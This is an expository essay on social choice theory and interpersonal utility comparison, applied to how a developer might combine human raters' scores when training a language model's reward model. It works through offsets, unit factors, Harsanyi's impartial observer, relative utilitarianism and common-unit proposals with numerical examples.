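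A simple example shows the conflict for a rule that treats people alike. Write each outcome as a pair, with Ana's utility first and Ben's second. Anonymity makes (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally good, because they only swap the two utilities. Under no comparability, we can double or triple Ana's numbers without changing the ranking, so (2, 0) and (3, 0) are each as good as (0, 1), and therefore as good as each other. But Ana prefers (3, 0) and Ben is indifferent, so this violates strong Pareto. A developer who regards people's utilities as wholly incomparable therefore can't complain that a particular method of adding is unfair to Karim or Ruth, since no rule that treats people alike meets the other conditions either.

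One way out is to give up independence. Suppose the developer rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. With only A and B available, the answers tie. If we add a third answer, worth 5 to Ana and 0 to Ben, A beats B by 1⅔ to 1, though neither person has changed their mind about A or B. Many people would accept that oddity to get a workable rule, but Baccelli argues that dropping independence also introduces comparisons between people. The example supports this, because rescaling treats the distance from worst to best as equal for everyone.

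### From a common unit to the plain sum

The result changes under unit comparability, where the planner can compare differences in utility between people but not levels. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that independence, strong Pareto and anonymity then leave only one rule, the plain sum of utilities. They also assume at least three options, a complete ranking without cycles, and a rule that works for every possible list of bounded utility functions. They adapted the proof from one that John Milnor had used for decisions under uncertainty.

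To illustrate the argument, suppose answer A is worth 10 to Ana and 40 to Ben, or (10, 40), and answer B is worth (0, 60). A better version of A, worth (20, 40), would have the same sum as B. Unit comparability lets us move Ben's zero point without moving Ana's, so we subtract 40 from his numbers. The better version of A is now worth (20, 0) and B is worth (0, 20), so by anonymity they are equally good. By strong Pareto, the real A is worse than the better version, because Ana gets 10 less and Ben gets the same. A is therefore worse than B, which has the larger sum. With more people, we can turn any list of utilities into another with the same sum through a series of transfers between two people, and apply the argument to each transfer.

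The proof uses every condition. It compares B with an answer that nobody wrote, so the rule has to cover every possible list of utilities and there must be a third option. Independence and strong Pareto ensure that only the utility numbers matter, not which answer they belong to. Roberts reports that without anonymity, the planner could give people different weights in the sum, and when two weighted sums are equal, the ranking may depend on something other than utility.

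The theorem is closely related to Harsanyi's. When a planner mixes the same third prospect into two gambles, everyone's expected utility shrinks by the same factor and shifts by a constant that can differ from person to person. Unit comparability allows exactly this kind of change. D'Aspremont and Mongin prove that once only utilities matter, the planner's fourth VNM condition is equivalent to unit comparability in this formal sense. Harsanyi's planner therefore treats the numbers as if they had a common unit. But d'Aspremont and Mongin acknowledge the objection that ignoring such changes is necessary for comparing people's gains and may not be sufficient. Unequal weights can still be built into the units, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

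The theorem also needs caution as an argument for adding. Under unit comparability, the planner can't compare who is worse off, and according to d'Aspremont and Gevers, this is why the sum is indifferent to inequality. If levels are comparable too, the proof fails, because we can no longer move Ben's zero on its own. Leximin is one rule that is then allowed. It chooses the option whose worst-off person is best off and uses the next-worst-off person to break ties. Unlike the sum, it needs the zeros to be right. With the original numbers it chooses A, because Ana is the worst off either way and gets 10 instead of 0. If we add 100 to Ana's numbers, it chooses B, because Ben is now the worst off and prefers B.

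Blackorby and Bossert report that, even under full comparability, the only rules for three or more people that satisfy anonymity, strong Pareto and two further conditions are leximin and rules that rank options by the sum of utilities, except possibly in ties. The first further condition is that people who are indifferent between the options don't affect the ranking. The second rules out always siding with the better-off person. If we replace the second with continuity, so that tiny changes in utility can't cause jumps in the ranking, only the sum remains.

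Roberts finds full comparability restrictive. Suppose a planner who cares about inequality judges (10, 10) to be as good as (8, 14). Under full comparability, the planner must also judge (10, 10) to be as good as (9, 12) or (6, 18), since a change of zero and unit turns each comparison into the others. The planner therefore can't object more to inequality as it grows. Roberts distinguishes between holding that finer comparisons are meaningless and merely lacking the information to make them. A developer usually just lacks the information. If a model's advice leaves some users badly off, the developer may have good reason to care, even if the ratings don't show who those users are.

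### Scores as offset and unit

So far the numbers have been utilities. A rater's scores add another layer, because the rater has to turn a utility into a position on a scale. Suppose that a common unit of utility exists, and let *u* be a rater's utility for an answer in that unit. The simplest model of the rater's score *s* is

*s* = *a* + *b*·*u*

where *a* is the rater's offset and *b*, which is above zero, is the rater's unit factor. A severe rater has a low *a*. A rater who spreads scores widely for a given difference in utility has a large *b*. One point from that rater stands for 1/*b* units of utility, so a large factor means a small unit. The model is a simplification, since nobody can score above 100 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a rater may use the middle of the scale differently from its ends.

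The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the offset problem for elections in which voters grade the candidates. If some voters are tougher graders than others, we can't infer that an A from one voter is a stronger endorsement than a B from another. Differences in *b* are harder to notice, because two raters can have the same average score even when the sizes of their points are very different.

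At the start, Ruth gave answer A 80 and answer B 40, and Karim gave them 60 and 75. We write *D* for a rater's utility for A minus the same rater's utility for B. From the scores, we can work out that *b*·*D* is 40 for Ruth and −15 for Karim, but we can't work out *b* and *D* separately.

| | Ruth's *b* | Ruth's *D* | Karim's *b* | Karim's *D* | Sum of *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal factors | 10 | 4 | 10 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
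| Unequal factors | 40 | 1 | 5 | −3 | −2 |

Both rows produce exactly the same four scores. A is better in the top row and B is better in the bottom one.

Collecting more scores from Ruth and Karim would not help. For any positive number *k*, we can multiply a rater's utilities by *k* and divide the factor by *k*, and every score stays the same because (*b*/*k*)·(*k*·*u*) = *b*·*u*. A rater with strong feelings and a small factor can therefore give the same scores as one with mild feelings and a large factor. Offsets have the same problem, since a low average can come from harsh scoring or from real dissatisfaction with every answer.

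If the model is right, the scores show the relative sizes of a single rater's differences in utility. If Ruth gives a third answer 60, its utility to her is halfway between those of A and B. So scores at best provide cardinal utilities without comparability between raters, and Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility remains in that case. A developer who adds scores as if they were utilities also assumes that everyone has the same *b*.

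Raters' units are easier to compare when the raters are estimating the same fact. If Ruth and Karim both judge the accuracy of a hundred answers and make only small errors, *u* is the same quantity for both, and plotting his scores against hers gives a line whose slope is his factor divided by hers. This doesn't work for preferences, because the slope would depend on how their tastes are related as well as how they use the scale. The developer then has to get a common unit from outside the scores, for example by assuming that everyone's utilities are equally spread out.

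### When unequal factors change the winner

Unequal factors don't always lead to the wrong answer. To see when they do, suppose every rater scores both A and B. A rater's score difference is

(*a* + *b*·*u*(A)) − (*a* + *b*·*u*(B)) = *b*·*D*

because the offset appears in both scores and cancels. Let E stand for the average over all raters. The average score difference is then

E[*b*·*D*] = E[*b*]·E[*D*] + Cov(*b*, *D*)

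This is the definition of the covariance, rearranged. Cov(*b*, *D*) is positive if raters with large factors tend to like A more than other raters do, and negative if they tend to like it less. The developer wants to know the sign of E[*D*], the average utility difference. E[*b*] is positive, so E[*b*]·E[*D*] has the same sign as E[*D*]. The winner changes only if the covariance has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude than E[*b*]·E[*D*].

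Suppose 60% of raters score widely and slightly prefer A, while 40% score narrowly and prefer B twice as strongly.

| | Share of raters | *b* | *D* | *b*·*D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide scorers | 60% | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Narrow scorers | 40% | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Average | | 2.2 | −0.2 | 1.0 |

Average utility favours B by 0.2, but average scores favour A by 1.0. The product of the averages is 2.2 × (−0.2) = −0.44, but the covariance of 1.44 outweighs it. Hiring more raters from the same population would make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. A majority vote would also choose A, since 60% of the raters prefer it. If we exchange the factors, so that the people who prefer B are the wide scorers, the average score difference becomes 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.8. B then correctly wins, but by an exaggerated margin.

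We can also write the condition in terms of the correlation ρ between *b* and *D*. When ρ has the opposite sign to E[*D*], the scores choose the wrong answer if

|ρ| × σ(*b*)/E[*b*] > |E[*D*]|/σ(*D*)

where σ is the standard deviation. The left side is larger when factors vary a lot relative to their average. The right side is small when the raters disagree strongly but the average difference between the answers is slight. In the example the correlation is 1, because each group has one factor and one preference. With the same averages and spreads, a correlation above about 0.31 would have been enough to reverse the result. Close contests between answers that divide people are therefore the most exposed, and for answers that nearly everyone ranks the same way, unequal factors hardly matter.

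If the factors are unrelated to people's preferences, the covariance is zero and the ranking stays the same in a large sample. Suppose 60% of those who prefer A and 60% of those who prefer B are wide scorers. The average score difference is then −0.44, so B wins. In a small sample, the wide scorers may still be concentrated by chance among those who prefer A. If the developer draws five raters at random from this population, B wins about 57% of the time, compared with 66% if everyone had the same factor. With 100 raters, B wins about 89% of the time, compared with 91%. Most of the remaining risk then comes from drawing too many people who prefer A, so equal factors would do little to reduce it.

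Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, proves a more general result. He assumes that each person's reported utility must be multiplied by an unknown constant before it can be compared with anyone else's, and that the reports also contain random errors. The constants are independent of one another and of the errors, and they have the same expected value and bounded variance. If the average squared utility is also bounded, then in a large enough population the option with the highest sum of uncorrected reports will almost certainly be the best or close to it.

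The theorem can require a very large population. In Pivato's example, utilities lie between −9 and 9, the constants have a variance of 1 and the errors a variance of 5. His formula then gives 600,000 as the number of people needed for a 99% probability of coming within 0.2 of the best possible average. That number is sufficient for any utilities that meet his conditions, so particular cases may need far fewer. A developer who gets three to five judgements per comparison has far too few for any single comparison, but a reward model can pool evidence across comparisons. If raters generally prefer concise answers, thousands of them may contribute to what the model learns about that preference.

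Pivato's constant turns reports into comparable utilities, so it corresponds to 1/*b* in the model of scores. He requires its expected value to be the same whatever utility a person reports, whereas the condition from the covariance formula is that *b* be uncorrelated with the person's true preference. Either condition is enough to preserve the ranking in a large sample. The 60–40 example fails both, since people who report a preference for A have a constant of ⅓ and people who report a preference for B have a constant of 1.

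Having many raters therefore helps only if scale use and taste are unrelated, but the two may be linked. A contractor may tell its raters to avoid the middle of the scale and also recruit mostly young programmers. People who share a language may share both a habit of moderate scoring and a taste for a certain tone. The developer can't measure how strong these links are from the scores alone, because that would require separating *b* from *D*.

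### Who scores which answers

The offset cancelled above because every rater scored both answers. Developers often can't arrange that, and the effect of offsets then depends on how they assign answers to raters.

| Who scores A and B | Expected difference in average scores | Effect of offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone scores both | E[*b*·*D*] | None |
| Separate raters, drawn at random from one pool | E[*b*·*D*] | Noise, which shrinks as raters increase |
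| Different groups | E[*a* + *b*·*u*(A)] in one group minus E[*a* + *b*·*u*(B)] in the other | Bias, which does not shrink |

Suppose offsets vary between raters with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the developer draws four raters for A and four others for B. The average offset for each answer has a variance of 100/4 = 25, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of 50 and a standard deviation of about 7 points. If B should lead by 5 points and the offsets follow a bell curve, the offsets alone will put A ahead about 24% of the time. This would almost never happen with 100 raters per answer, and it couldn't happen if the same four people scored both answers, because their offsets would cancel. But random assignment doesn't remove the covariance between *b* and *D*, so unequal factors can still put the wrong answer ahead however many raters there are.

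Suppose one contractor's raters score all the A answers and another's score all the B answers. If A's raters are 8 points more lenient on average and B deserves to lead by 5, A wins by 3, even with ten times as many raters. This could easily happen if a developer hired a new contractor when it released a new model. If the new contractor's raters were more lenient, the reward model would learn to favour whatever distinguishes the new model's answers, such as their length or layout, because the more lenient raters would have scored the answers with those features.

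Assigning different groups to different answers also requires a stronger assumption about comparability. If Ana scores only A and Ben scores only B, the developer is comparing Ana's level with Ben's, and moving her zero can change the winner even if they share a unit. The developer needs full comparability, or at least some reason to think that the two groups would have given the same answer the same average score. Equal offsets wouldn't guarantee equal averages, because one group might enjoy most answers more.

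Overlap between the groups can help. If Ana scores A and C while Ben scores C and B, the developer can estimate A's lead over B by adding Ana's lead for A over C to Ben's lead for C over B. Each rater's offset cancels when their two scores are subtracted. But because the total combines their views of different pairs, if they disagree about C it may not match the lead that either of them, or the two together, would give A over B. The method works well when raters are estimating the same quality and less well when their tastes differ.

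The zero point also matters when scores are added rather than averaged and answers have different numbers of raters. Suppose five people give answer A a 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and three people give answer B a 4. The sums are 15 and 12, so A ranks higher. If the developer recodes the same scale to run from −2 to 2, the sums become 0 and 3, and B ranks higher. B's average is one point higher than A's under either coding.

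## Where a common unit of utility could come from

A developer can't tell from the scores alone whether one of Ruth's points stands for as much utility as one of Karim's, so adding them requires a common unit from another source. People often compare one another's gains in everyday life. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of someone who wants to give a spare Mozart concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most. Some economists and philosophers have proposed ways to make such comparisons exact, while others have denied that this is possible.

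### The impartial observer

Harsanyi proposed a thought experiment in which an observer ranks policies without knowing which of the affected people they will be, with an equal chance of being each one. The observer would take on that person's tastes and character as well as their circumstances. Harsanyi held that one policy is morally better than another if such an observer would prefer it.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk set out the two further premises that the theorem needs: the observer's preferences over gambles meet the VNM conditions, and an observer who was certain to be Ruth would rank all gambles as Ruth does. The observer's utility for being Ruth must then be Ruth's own VNM utility with a different zero and unit. Let *w* be the observer's utility for being Ruth with the present model and *v* the observer's utility for being Ruth with her best model. If Ruth's own utility is *R*, on the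 scale from 0 to 1 that we used for Harsanyi's other theorem, the observer's utility for being her is *w* + (*v* − *w*)*R*. The same formula applies to Karim, with his own *w* and *v*. Because the observer is equally likely to be either person, the value of a policy is the average of these two utilities.

Harsanyi wrote in 1955 that this average follows "without any additional ethical postulates" (quoted in the forum post *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*). The equal chances rule out favouritism, but the units come from the gaps between *v* and *w*, which depend on how much the observer thinks is at stake in being Ruth or Karim. Suppose two observers compare the best cooking answers, which take Ruth from 0 to 1, with somewhat better programming answers, which take Karim from 0 to 0.6.

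| | First observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|
| Being Ruth: present model, best model | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Being Karim: present model, best model | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| Value of the best cooking answers | ½(0.7 + 0.2) = 0.45 | ½(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.40 |
| Value of the better programming answers | ½(0.3 + 0.44) = 0.37 | ½(0.4 + 0.56) = 0.48 |

Both observers are impartial and respect Ruth's and Karim's own preferences, but the first chooses the cooking answers and the second chooses the programming answers. They disagree because the first thinks Ruth and Karim have the same amount to gain, while the second thinks Karim has three times as much to gain as Ruth.

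Harsanyi answered that people are similar enough for observers to agree, at least in principle. He wrote a person's utility as *V*(*A*, *P*), where *A* is the person's situation and *P* lists the psychological traits that explain their tastes, such as the effects of their genes, education and experience. The function *V* represents the laws of psychology, so it is the same for everyone. If an observer knew those laws and Ruth's and Karim's traits, the comparison would be a matter of fact. Harsanyi admitted that we know very little about *V* and will make significant errors, especially about people from other cultures, but he argued that such errors don't make the comparisons meaningless.

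That reply is convincing about the possibility of error, but it doesn't show that observers with perfect knowledge would agree. Even if both knew exactly how Ruth and Karim would react to every answer, they might differ over which of the two lives they would rather have. The theorem starts from the observers' preferences, so agreement about the facts may not be enough. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, writers have often disputed Harsanyi's assumption that different observers would have the same preferences. In a later paper on the impartial observer, Mongin shows that without this assumption each observer has their own additive formula, which falls short of what utilitarians want. He also considers starting from judgements about utility itself, with a causal account of how to compare people. This leads to a formula that doesn't depend on the observer, but it is only a "generalized" utilitarian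 one.

We might try to combine the observers' preferences into one. *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) shows that this leads to a problem related to Arrow's impossibility theorem, and recommends looking for rules that violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. So a developer who used observers to weigh Ruth's preferences against Karim's would then have to decide how much weight to give each observer's preferences.

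A rating task could collect some judgements of this kind. Raters normally see a prompt and some answers, and learn nothing about the other raters, but a developer could describe two users and ask which of them a bad answer would hurt more. Most people would agree that a recipe that gives someone food poisoning does more harm than a reply whose tone irritates someone. Harsanyi was confident about comparing "the ordinary pleasures and calamities of human life" between people, but much less confident about comparing cultural experiences. He imagined people who claim to love a very esoteric form of abstract art, and thought an outsider might never find out whether they really enjoyed it or were deceiving themselves. He added that few decisions depend on such cases, but they may be common for a developer, because raters disagree a good deal about style and tone.

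### Everyone's best is 1 and everyone's worst is 0

A second approach, relative utilitarianism, needs no observer. The planner rescales each person's VNM utility so that their best option scores 1 and their worst scores 0, and then adds the scores. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) prove that this is the only rule that meets a set of weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. The main change is to the independence condition, which, as they describe it, no longer requires the planner to ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another.

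Dhillon and Mertens's argument for the change, taken from a passage quoted at the start of their paper, is that we can't tell who cares more about two answers without knowing how each person compares them with other options. With only two options, everyone who isn't indifferent gives 1 to one answer and 0 to the other, however much they care, so relative utilitarianism is just a majority vote.

With more options, the rule does use the sizes of differences, but only relative to each person's own range. This is a problem when someone cares little about which option is chosen. Suppose Ruth has a nut allergy, and a recipe has three versions, one with a full warning, one with a brief warning and one with no warning. Karim and Mei find warnings slightly tedious. To test the rule, suppose we somehow know everyone's utilities in a common unit.

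| | Ruth | Karim | Mei | Sum | Sum after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full warning | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Brief warning | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 41 | 1.4 |
| No warning | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

After rescaling, Karim's and Mei's slight annoyance counts for as much as Ruth's health, and the recipe without a warning wins. The rule also makes a person's weight change abruptly. If Mei were completely indifferent, her best and worst options would have equal utility, so we couldn't rescale her utility and would have to leave her out. If she had even the faintest preference, she would count as much as anyone.

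Defenders can say that this is what equal treatment means. In an election, nobody gets extra votes for caring more, and a rule that gave more weight to strong feelings would give people a reason to exaggerate them. This is a reasonable defence of a voting procedure, but it is less convincing for a developer who wants to know which recipe does people more good, since Ruth does have more at stake.

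They can also widen the range of options. If everyone's scale runs from the worst thing that could happen to them to the best, a tedious warning takes up only a tiny part of Karim's scale. Suppose each person's range is 100 units. Then the full warning scores 1 in total and the missing warning 0.02, so Ruth gets her warning. But the scores now depend on remote possibilities. If Ruth also dreads something so terrible that it stretches her range to 1,000 units, her interest in the warning shrinks from 1 to 0.1, and her influence on every other ordinary choice shrinks by the same factor. It seems odd that she should lose influence over these choices because she has more to fear.

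This unit is the easiest one for a rating task to imitate. If a rater's scores follow *s* = *a* + *b*·*u*, we can subtract the rater's lowest score from each score and divide by the gap between the highest and lowest. This removes the offset *a* and the unit factor *b* and leaves the rater's utility on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the scale depends on which answers the rater saw. If they were all good, the calculation stretches trivial differences to fill the scale, and for an open-ended request nobody may have written the best possible answer. Like standardizing scores by their spread, the calculation also removes any real difference in how much raters care.

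### Shared endpoints

Relative utilitarianism allows Ruth's best answer to be Karim's worst. Boutilier (2003) sets a stricter condition. He was writing about software that makes decisions for a user whose utility function is unknown, so it averages over the functions the user might have. He points out that the software's decisions then depend on how we represent each function, just as a sum of Ruth's and Karim's utilities depends on their units.

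Ethayarajh and Jurafsky summarize his condition, which he called extremum equivalence, and apply it to raters. All the utility functions must agree on which outcome is best and which is worst. They must also give the best outcome the same number, and the worst outcome the same lower number.

When raters agree on the endpoints of a scale, the numbers in between have a shared meaning. Suppose Ruth and Karim are judging translations, and both give 1 to a perfect translation and 0 to gibberish. If a draft is worth 0.7 to both of them, they both find it exactly as good as a 70% chance of the perfect translation and a 30% chance of gibberish. Without shared endpoints, Karim's 0.7 could refer to a gamble between two answers that Ruth ranks in the opposite order.

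The condition can't establish that the distance between the endpoints matters equally to both raters. Ruth may need the translation for a visa application, while Karim is curious about the words of a song. They can agree completely about what is best and worst even though Ruth has much more to lose, so giving both distances the value 1 is a decision to count them equally. This objection doesn't apply when raters are only estimating how accurate a translation is, because their own needs are irrelevant to that estimate.

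Based on this condition, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky advise showing every rater two reference answers, one of the highest quality and one of the lowest. Two are needed because the equation *s* = *a* + *b*·*u* has two unknowns for each rater, *a* and *b*, and a reference with a known utility gives only one equation. If Ruth scores the perfect translation 95, gibberish 5 and a draft 50, she places the draft halfway between them. If Karim gives 70, 50 and 65, he places it three quarters of the way up, although his scores cover a much narrower range.

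They think this can work for machine translation. WMT, a regular competition between translation systems, has followed much of the same advice since 2017, using continuous scales, high-quality references and professional translators. But they argue that the approach can't work for stories or conversation, because excellent answers are too diverse for any one of them to be everybody's best. A blank reply, which looks like a natural lower endpoint, isn't entirely safe either, because many people would rather get one than dangerous advice.

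### A change that everyone values equally

Endpoints fix the whole length of each person's scale. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, instead look for something outside people's heads that can serve as a measuring stick. In their first example, each outcome consists of some amount *x* of one good and some amount *y* of another, and person *i*'s utility is

*u*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *v*ᵢ(*y*)

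Each person has their own *v*ᵢ, so people can value the second good in completely different ways. But giving anyone *t* more units of the first good raises their utility by exactly *t*, whatever they had before. So for everyone, one unit of utility is the value of one more unit of the first good.

To apply this to a language model, let *x* be the number of minutes the model saves every user each day, and let *y* be the style of its answers. Suppose Ruth would give up three minutes a day for formal answers and Karim would give up five for informal ones. Measured in minutes, the total for the informal style is two higher than the total for the formal style.

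In general, a common unit is any family of changes to the outcome, one for each amount *t*, in which the change of size *t* adds *t* to everyone's utility wherever that change is possible. The changes don't have to involve a physical good. Making a change of size 2 and then one of size 3 must have the same result as making one of size 5. Because we can describe the changes without mentioning anyone's preferences, Caradonna and Raines regard them as an objective scale. They prove that d'Aspremont and Gevers's argument for the plain sum still works when we consider only utilities with such a unit. This improves on the older result, which assumed that people's utilities were comparable.

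The change used as the common unit has to make everyone better off, so no such unit exists if people's preferences conflict so sharply that no change would do that. This would happen if answers varied only in length and tone, and Ruth and Karim wanted opposite things on both. In other cases there are many possible units, and they can lead to different decisions.

For preferences over gambles, Caradonna and Raines identify exactly which units are available. Their gambles are over sums of money, and everyone prefers more to less, but we can use any outcomes that people rank alike. Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer a full answer to a short one and a short one to a wrong one. On a scale from 0 for the wrong answer to 1 for the full one, the short answer is worth 0.8 to Ana and 0.5 to Ben. One possible unit is a shift of probability from the wrong answer to the full one, which raises both utilities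 equally on this scale. Another is a shift from the wrong answer to the short one. That shift raises Ana's utility more than Ben's, so to make it count equally we divide her numbers by 0.8 and his by 0.5.

| | Always the short answer | 64% full, 36% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unit: from wrong to full | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.30 | 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 |
| Unit: from wrong to short | 1 + 1 = 2.00 | 0.80 + 1.28 = 2.08 |

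The model that always writes the short answer is better under the first unit, but the riskier model is better under the second. Ana and Ben agree on the best and worst answers, so they meet Boutilier's condition, and both that condition and relative utilitarianism would give the first unit. But the second unit is just as objective and common to both people. Caradonna and Raines acknowledge that choosing between units requires further economic or moral considerations.

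They also prove that if people's preferences are diverse enough, every common unit leads to one of a small family of rules. One is a weighted sum of VNM utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, which includes relative utilitarianism as a special case. Another is the Nash product, which multiplies people's gains over the worst outcome. The rest are mixtures of these. A sum of the square roots of people's VNM utilities, for example, is not in the family. Harsanyi's critics had long complained that his choice of VNM utilities was arbitrary, because many other numbers represent the same ranking. The result partly answers them, since most of those other numbers have no common unit.

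Caradonna and Raines make "no claim" about "the literal felicities experienced by each individual". A common unit shows that a planner can consistently treat people's utilities as if they were on one scale, but not that a minute means as much to Karim, who has plenty of time, as to Ruth, who has two jobs. If it means more to her, adding up minutes will undervalue what she wants, and nothing in their framework would reveal the mistake.

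A rating task could supply this kind of unit more easily than it could supply an impartial observer. The developer could ask raters how much longer they would wait for the answer they prefer. Part of the assumption can be tested by adding the same delay to both answers, which shouldn't change anyone's choice. Money might also serve as a common unit, but it doesn't automatically qualify. Caradonna and Raines give an example with three households and two tax reforms that raise equal revenue. One reform looks better when the households' losses are added up in money at fixed prices, but the other looks better when they are added up in a genuine common unit.

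The unit could also come from the limits of perception. Francis Edgeworth suggested in 1881 that the smallest difference a person can notice is the same amount of utility for everyone. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Weighted Utilitarianism*, argue that people's choices alone reveal these differences, and derive a weighted sum in which the size of a person's just-noticeable difference determines their weight. A developer could estimate each rater's just-noticeable difference by giving them many pairs of answers that are almost equally good. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out the drawback that a more sensitive person gains more from the same improvement. A chef who notices every small change to a recipe would have far more influence than a student who can't tell the difference but depends on the recipe for dinner.

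### Whose benefit matters more

In all these proposals, the unit comes first and the moral decision afterwards. The philosopher John Broome reverses the order in *Weighing Goods* (1991). He thinks that when we judge that one person's benefit counts for more than another's, we are also deciding that it is larger. We can therefore judge which policies are better without first measuring Ruth's and Karim's gains. If our judgements satisfy Harsanyi's premises, we can choose units for Ruth and Karim so that the sum of their utilities matches those judgements, and on his view the size of a gain just means its size in those units.

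On this view, some disagreements cannot be stated. Someone might say that Ruth's gain is smaller than Karim's but matters more because she is worse off. If counting for more is what makes a benefit larger, this is a contradiction, and it becomes true by definition that we should maximize the total. Broome's defenders can reply that there was no earlier fact about the amounts that the definition could override. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare this to boxes in a warehouse. We can see which box is bigger by checking which fits through the door, but "twice the size" could refer to length, area or volume until somebody decides. If amounts of well-being are similarly unsettled, we are free to settle them so that adding is correct.

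A developer can collect judgements of this kind with the person trade-off, a method used by health economists and described by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk. Suppose that correcting a wrong answer for one user is worth 1, and that people judge tidier formatting for 20 users to be equally good. Then tidier formatting is worth 1/20 for each user. The questions are easy to ask, but dividing by 20 already assumes that benefits to different people add up, so the method can't be evidence for adding. Different raters will also give different answers, which the developer has to combine.

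In *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, Jacob Nebel (2022) argues that we can weigh people's benefits without comparing their size if we treat the weights as quantities with units of their own. He defends Harsanyi's view that the theorem supports a weighted sum even if such comparisons are impossible. Harsanyi said that a planner must act as if comparing people's gains, just as someone who has to bet must act as if assigning probabilities, even with little evidence.

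A builder can total a bill for cable and sand without comparing metres with kilograms, because prices convert both quantities into money. If cable costs £3 a metre and sand costs £0.50 a kilogram, ten metres of cable and 40 kilograms of sand cost £30 + £20 = £50. If we measure the cable in centimetres, its price becomes £0.03 a centimetre and the total stays the same. In Harsanyi's formula *W* = *aR* + *bK*, we can similarly read *a* as an amount of moral value per unit of Ruth's well-being and *b* as an amount of moral value per unit of Karim's. Measuring Karim's well-being in a smaller unit lowers *b*, just as measuring the cable in centimetres lowers its price per unit.

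Nebel argues that a planner can weigh people's interests without a common unit, so he doesn't offer a source for one. His argument helps a developer who will defend particular weights on moral grounds, but not one who says that every rater counts equally because every weight is 1. Equal weights don't by themselves make raters count equally, just as pricing cable at £1 a metre and sand at £1 a kilogram doesn't treat them equally in any interesting sense. A rating task can record that two raters' points have the same weight in the sum, but the developer needs a separate reason for giving them that weight.

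### Robbins, Arrow and later doubts

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that no observation could show that one person gets more satisfaction from something than another does. Ruth knows her own feelings by introspection, but she can't introspect on Karim's. Robbins accepted that people compare satisfactions in daily life and that governments have to, but he thought these comparisons rested on value judgements and that economists couldn't make them as scientists. Caradonna and Raines cite him, among others, for what they describe as a broad consensus that such comparisons need judgements from outside economics. If Robbins was right, a developer can still count every rater's points equally, but that is a policy choice, and the total doesn't measure how much people benefit.

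Kenneth Arrow went further in 1951. He held that comparing utilities between people has no meaning, since he took a utility function to be only a way of representing someone's choices. He also rejected the use of VNM utilities in ethics because he thought they merely express people's attitudes to gambling. His position later softened somewhat. Harsanyi cites a 1978 paper in which Arrow considered comparing levels of utility by imagining oneself in another person's position, but adding utilities requires comparing differences, not levels. In an interview published in 1987, which Caradonna and Raines quote, Arrow said of people's utilities, "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add." His doubt applies to ratings that express what people want, but not to raters' estimates of the same fact, which a developer can add.

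Harsanyi thought that philosophers influenced by logical positivism had greatly exaggerated the difficulty. Logical positivism holds that a claim about the world has meaning only if observation could verify it. Harsanyi's distinction between mistaken and meaningless judgements is a good answer to Arrow but a weaker one to Robbins, who could grant that the comparisons have meaning and still ask how anyone would check them. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends the comparisons partly because economists need them to deal with questions of equality and distribution. He uses Edgeworth's smallest perceptible increment, understood as an increment of happiness, to make them more precise.

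But happiness may be the wrong thing to measure if the developer wants to give people what they prefer. Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, is sceptical of the theory that a person's welfare consists in having their preferences satisfied. On that theory, a preference is satisfied when the world is as the person wants it to be, whatever they feel. Suppose Ruth wants a model's citations to be accurate but never checks them. Accurate citations satisfy her preference without making her any happier, so even with a perfect measure of happiness, the developer wouldn't know how much that preference should count against Karim's.

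## Whether a rating measures a rater's utility

Suppose a developer has found a common unit for Ruth and Karim, such as a minute saved. Under Harsanyi's theorem, the developer should then add the two raters' VNM utilities, but has only their scores. To treat the scores as VNM utilities, the developer must assume that the gaps between a rater's scores match how strongly the rater prefers one answer to another, and that strength of preference matches the rater's choices between gambles. If the developer wants the total to measure how much good the answers do, they must also assume that VNM utility measures good.

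### From scores to strength of preference

If Ruth gives one answer a 3 and another a 2, we learn which she prefers but not by how much. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe a rater on a three-point scale for whom the step from 1 to 2 is bigger than the step from 2 to 3. Suppose that for Ruth the first step is worth 3 units and the second is worth 1. A model whose answers all get a 2 is then worth 3 units more to her than one whose answers all get a 1. A model whose answers get a 1 half the time and a 3 the other half is worth only 2 units more, though both models average 2. Standardizing her scores, by subtracting her average and dividing by their spread, doesn't help, because the two steps stay equal. Careful instructions may encourage raters to use equal steps, but the developer can't verify that they do.

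Whole-number scores can mislead even when the steps between them are equal. Suppose a rater privately values a text at some number between 0 and 5, then rounds up to give a score from 1 to 5.

| | Worth of two texts | Average worth | Scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1.9, 1.9 | 1.9 | 2, 2 | 2 |
| Model Y | 1.1, 2.1 | 1.6 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |

The rater gets more from X, but Y has the higher average score because rounding adds 0.9 to each of Y's texts and only 0.1 to each of X's. This 0.8 advantage outweighs the 0.3 by which Y's average worth falls short of X's. In general, the scores reverse the rater's preference when the extra amount that rounding adds to the worse model's average is larger than the difference in average worth. Rounding up adds less than a full point, so this can only happen when the models' average worth differs by less than a point. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky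 note that such small differences are common, since a new system is often only slightly better than the last one.

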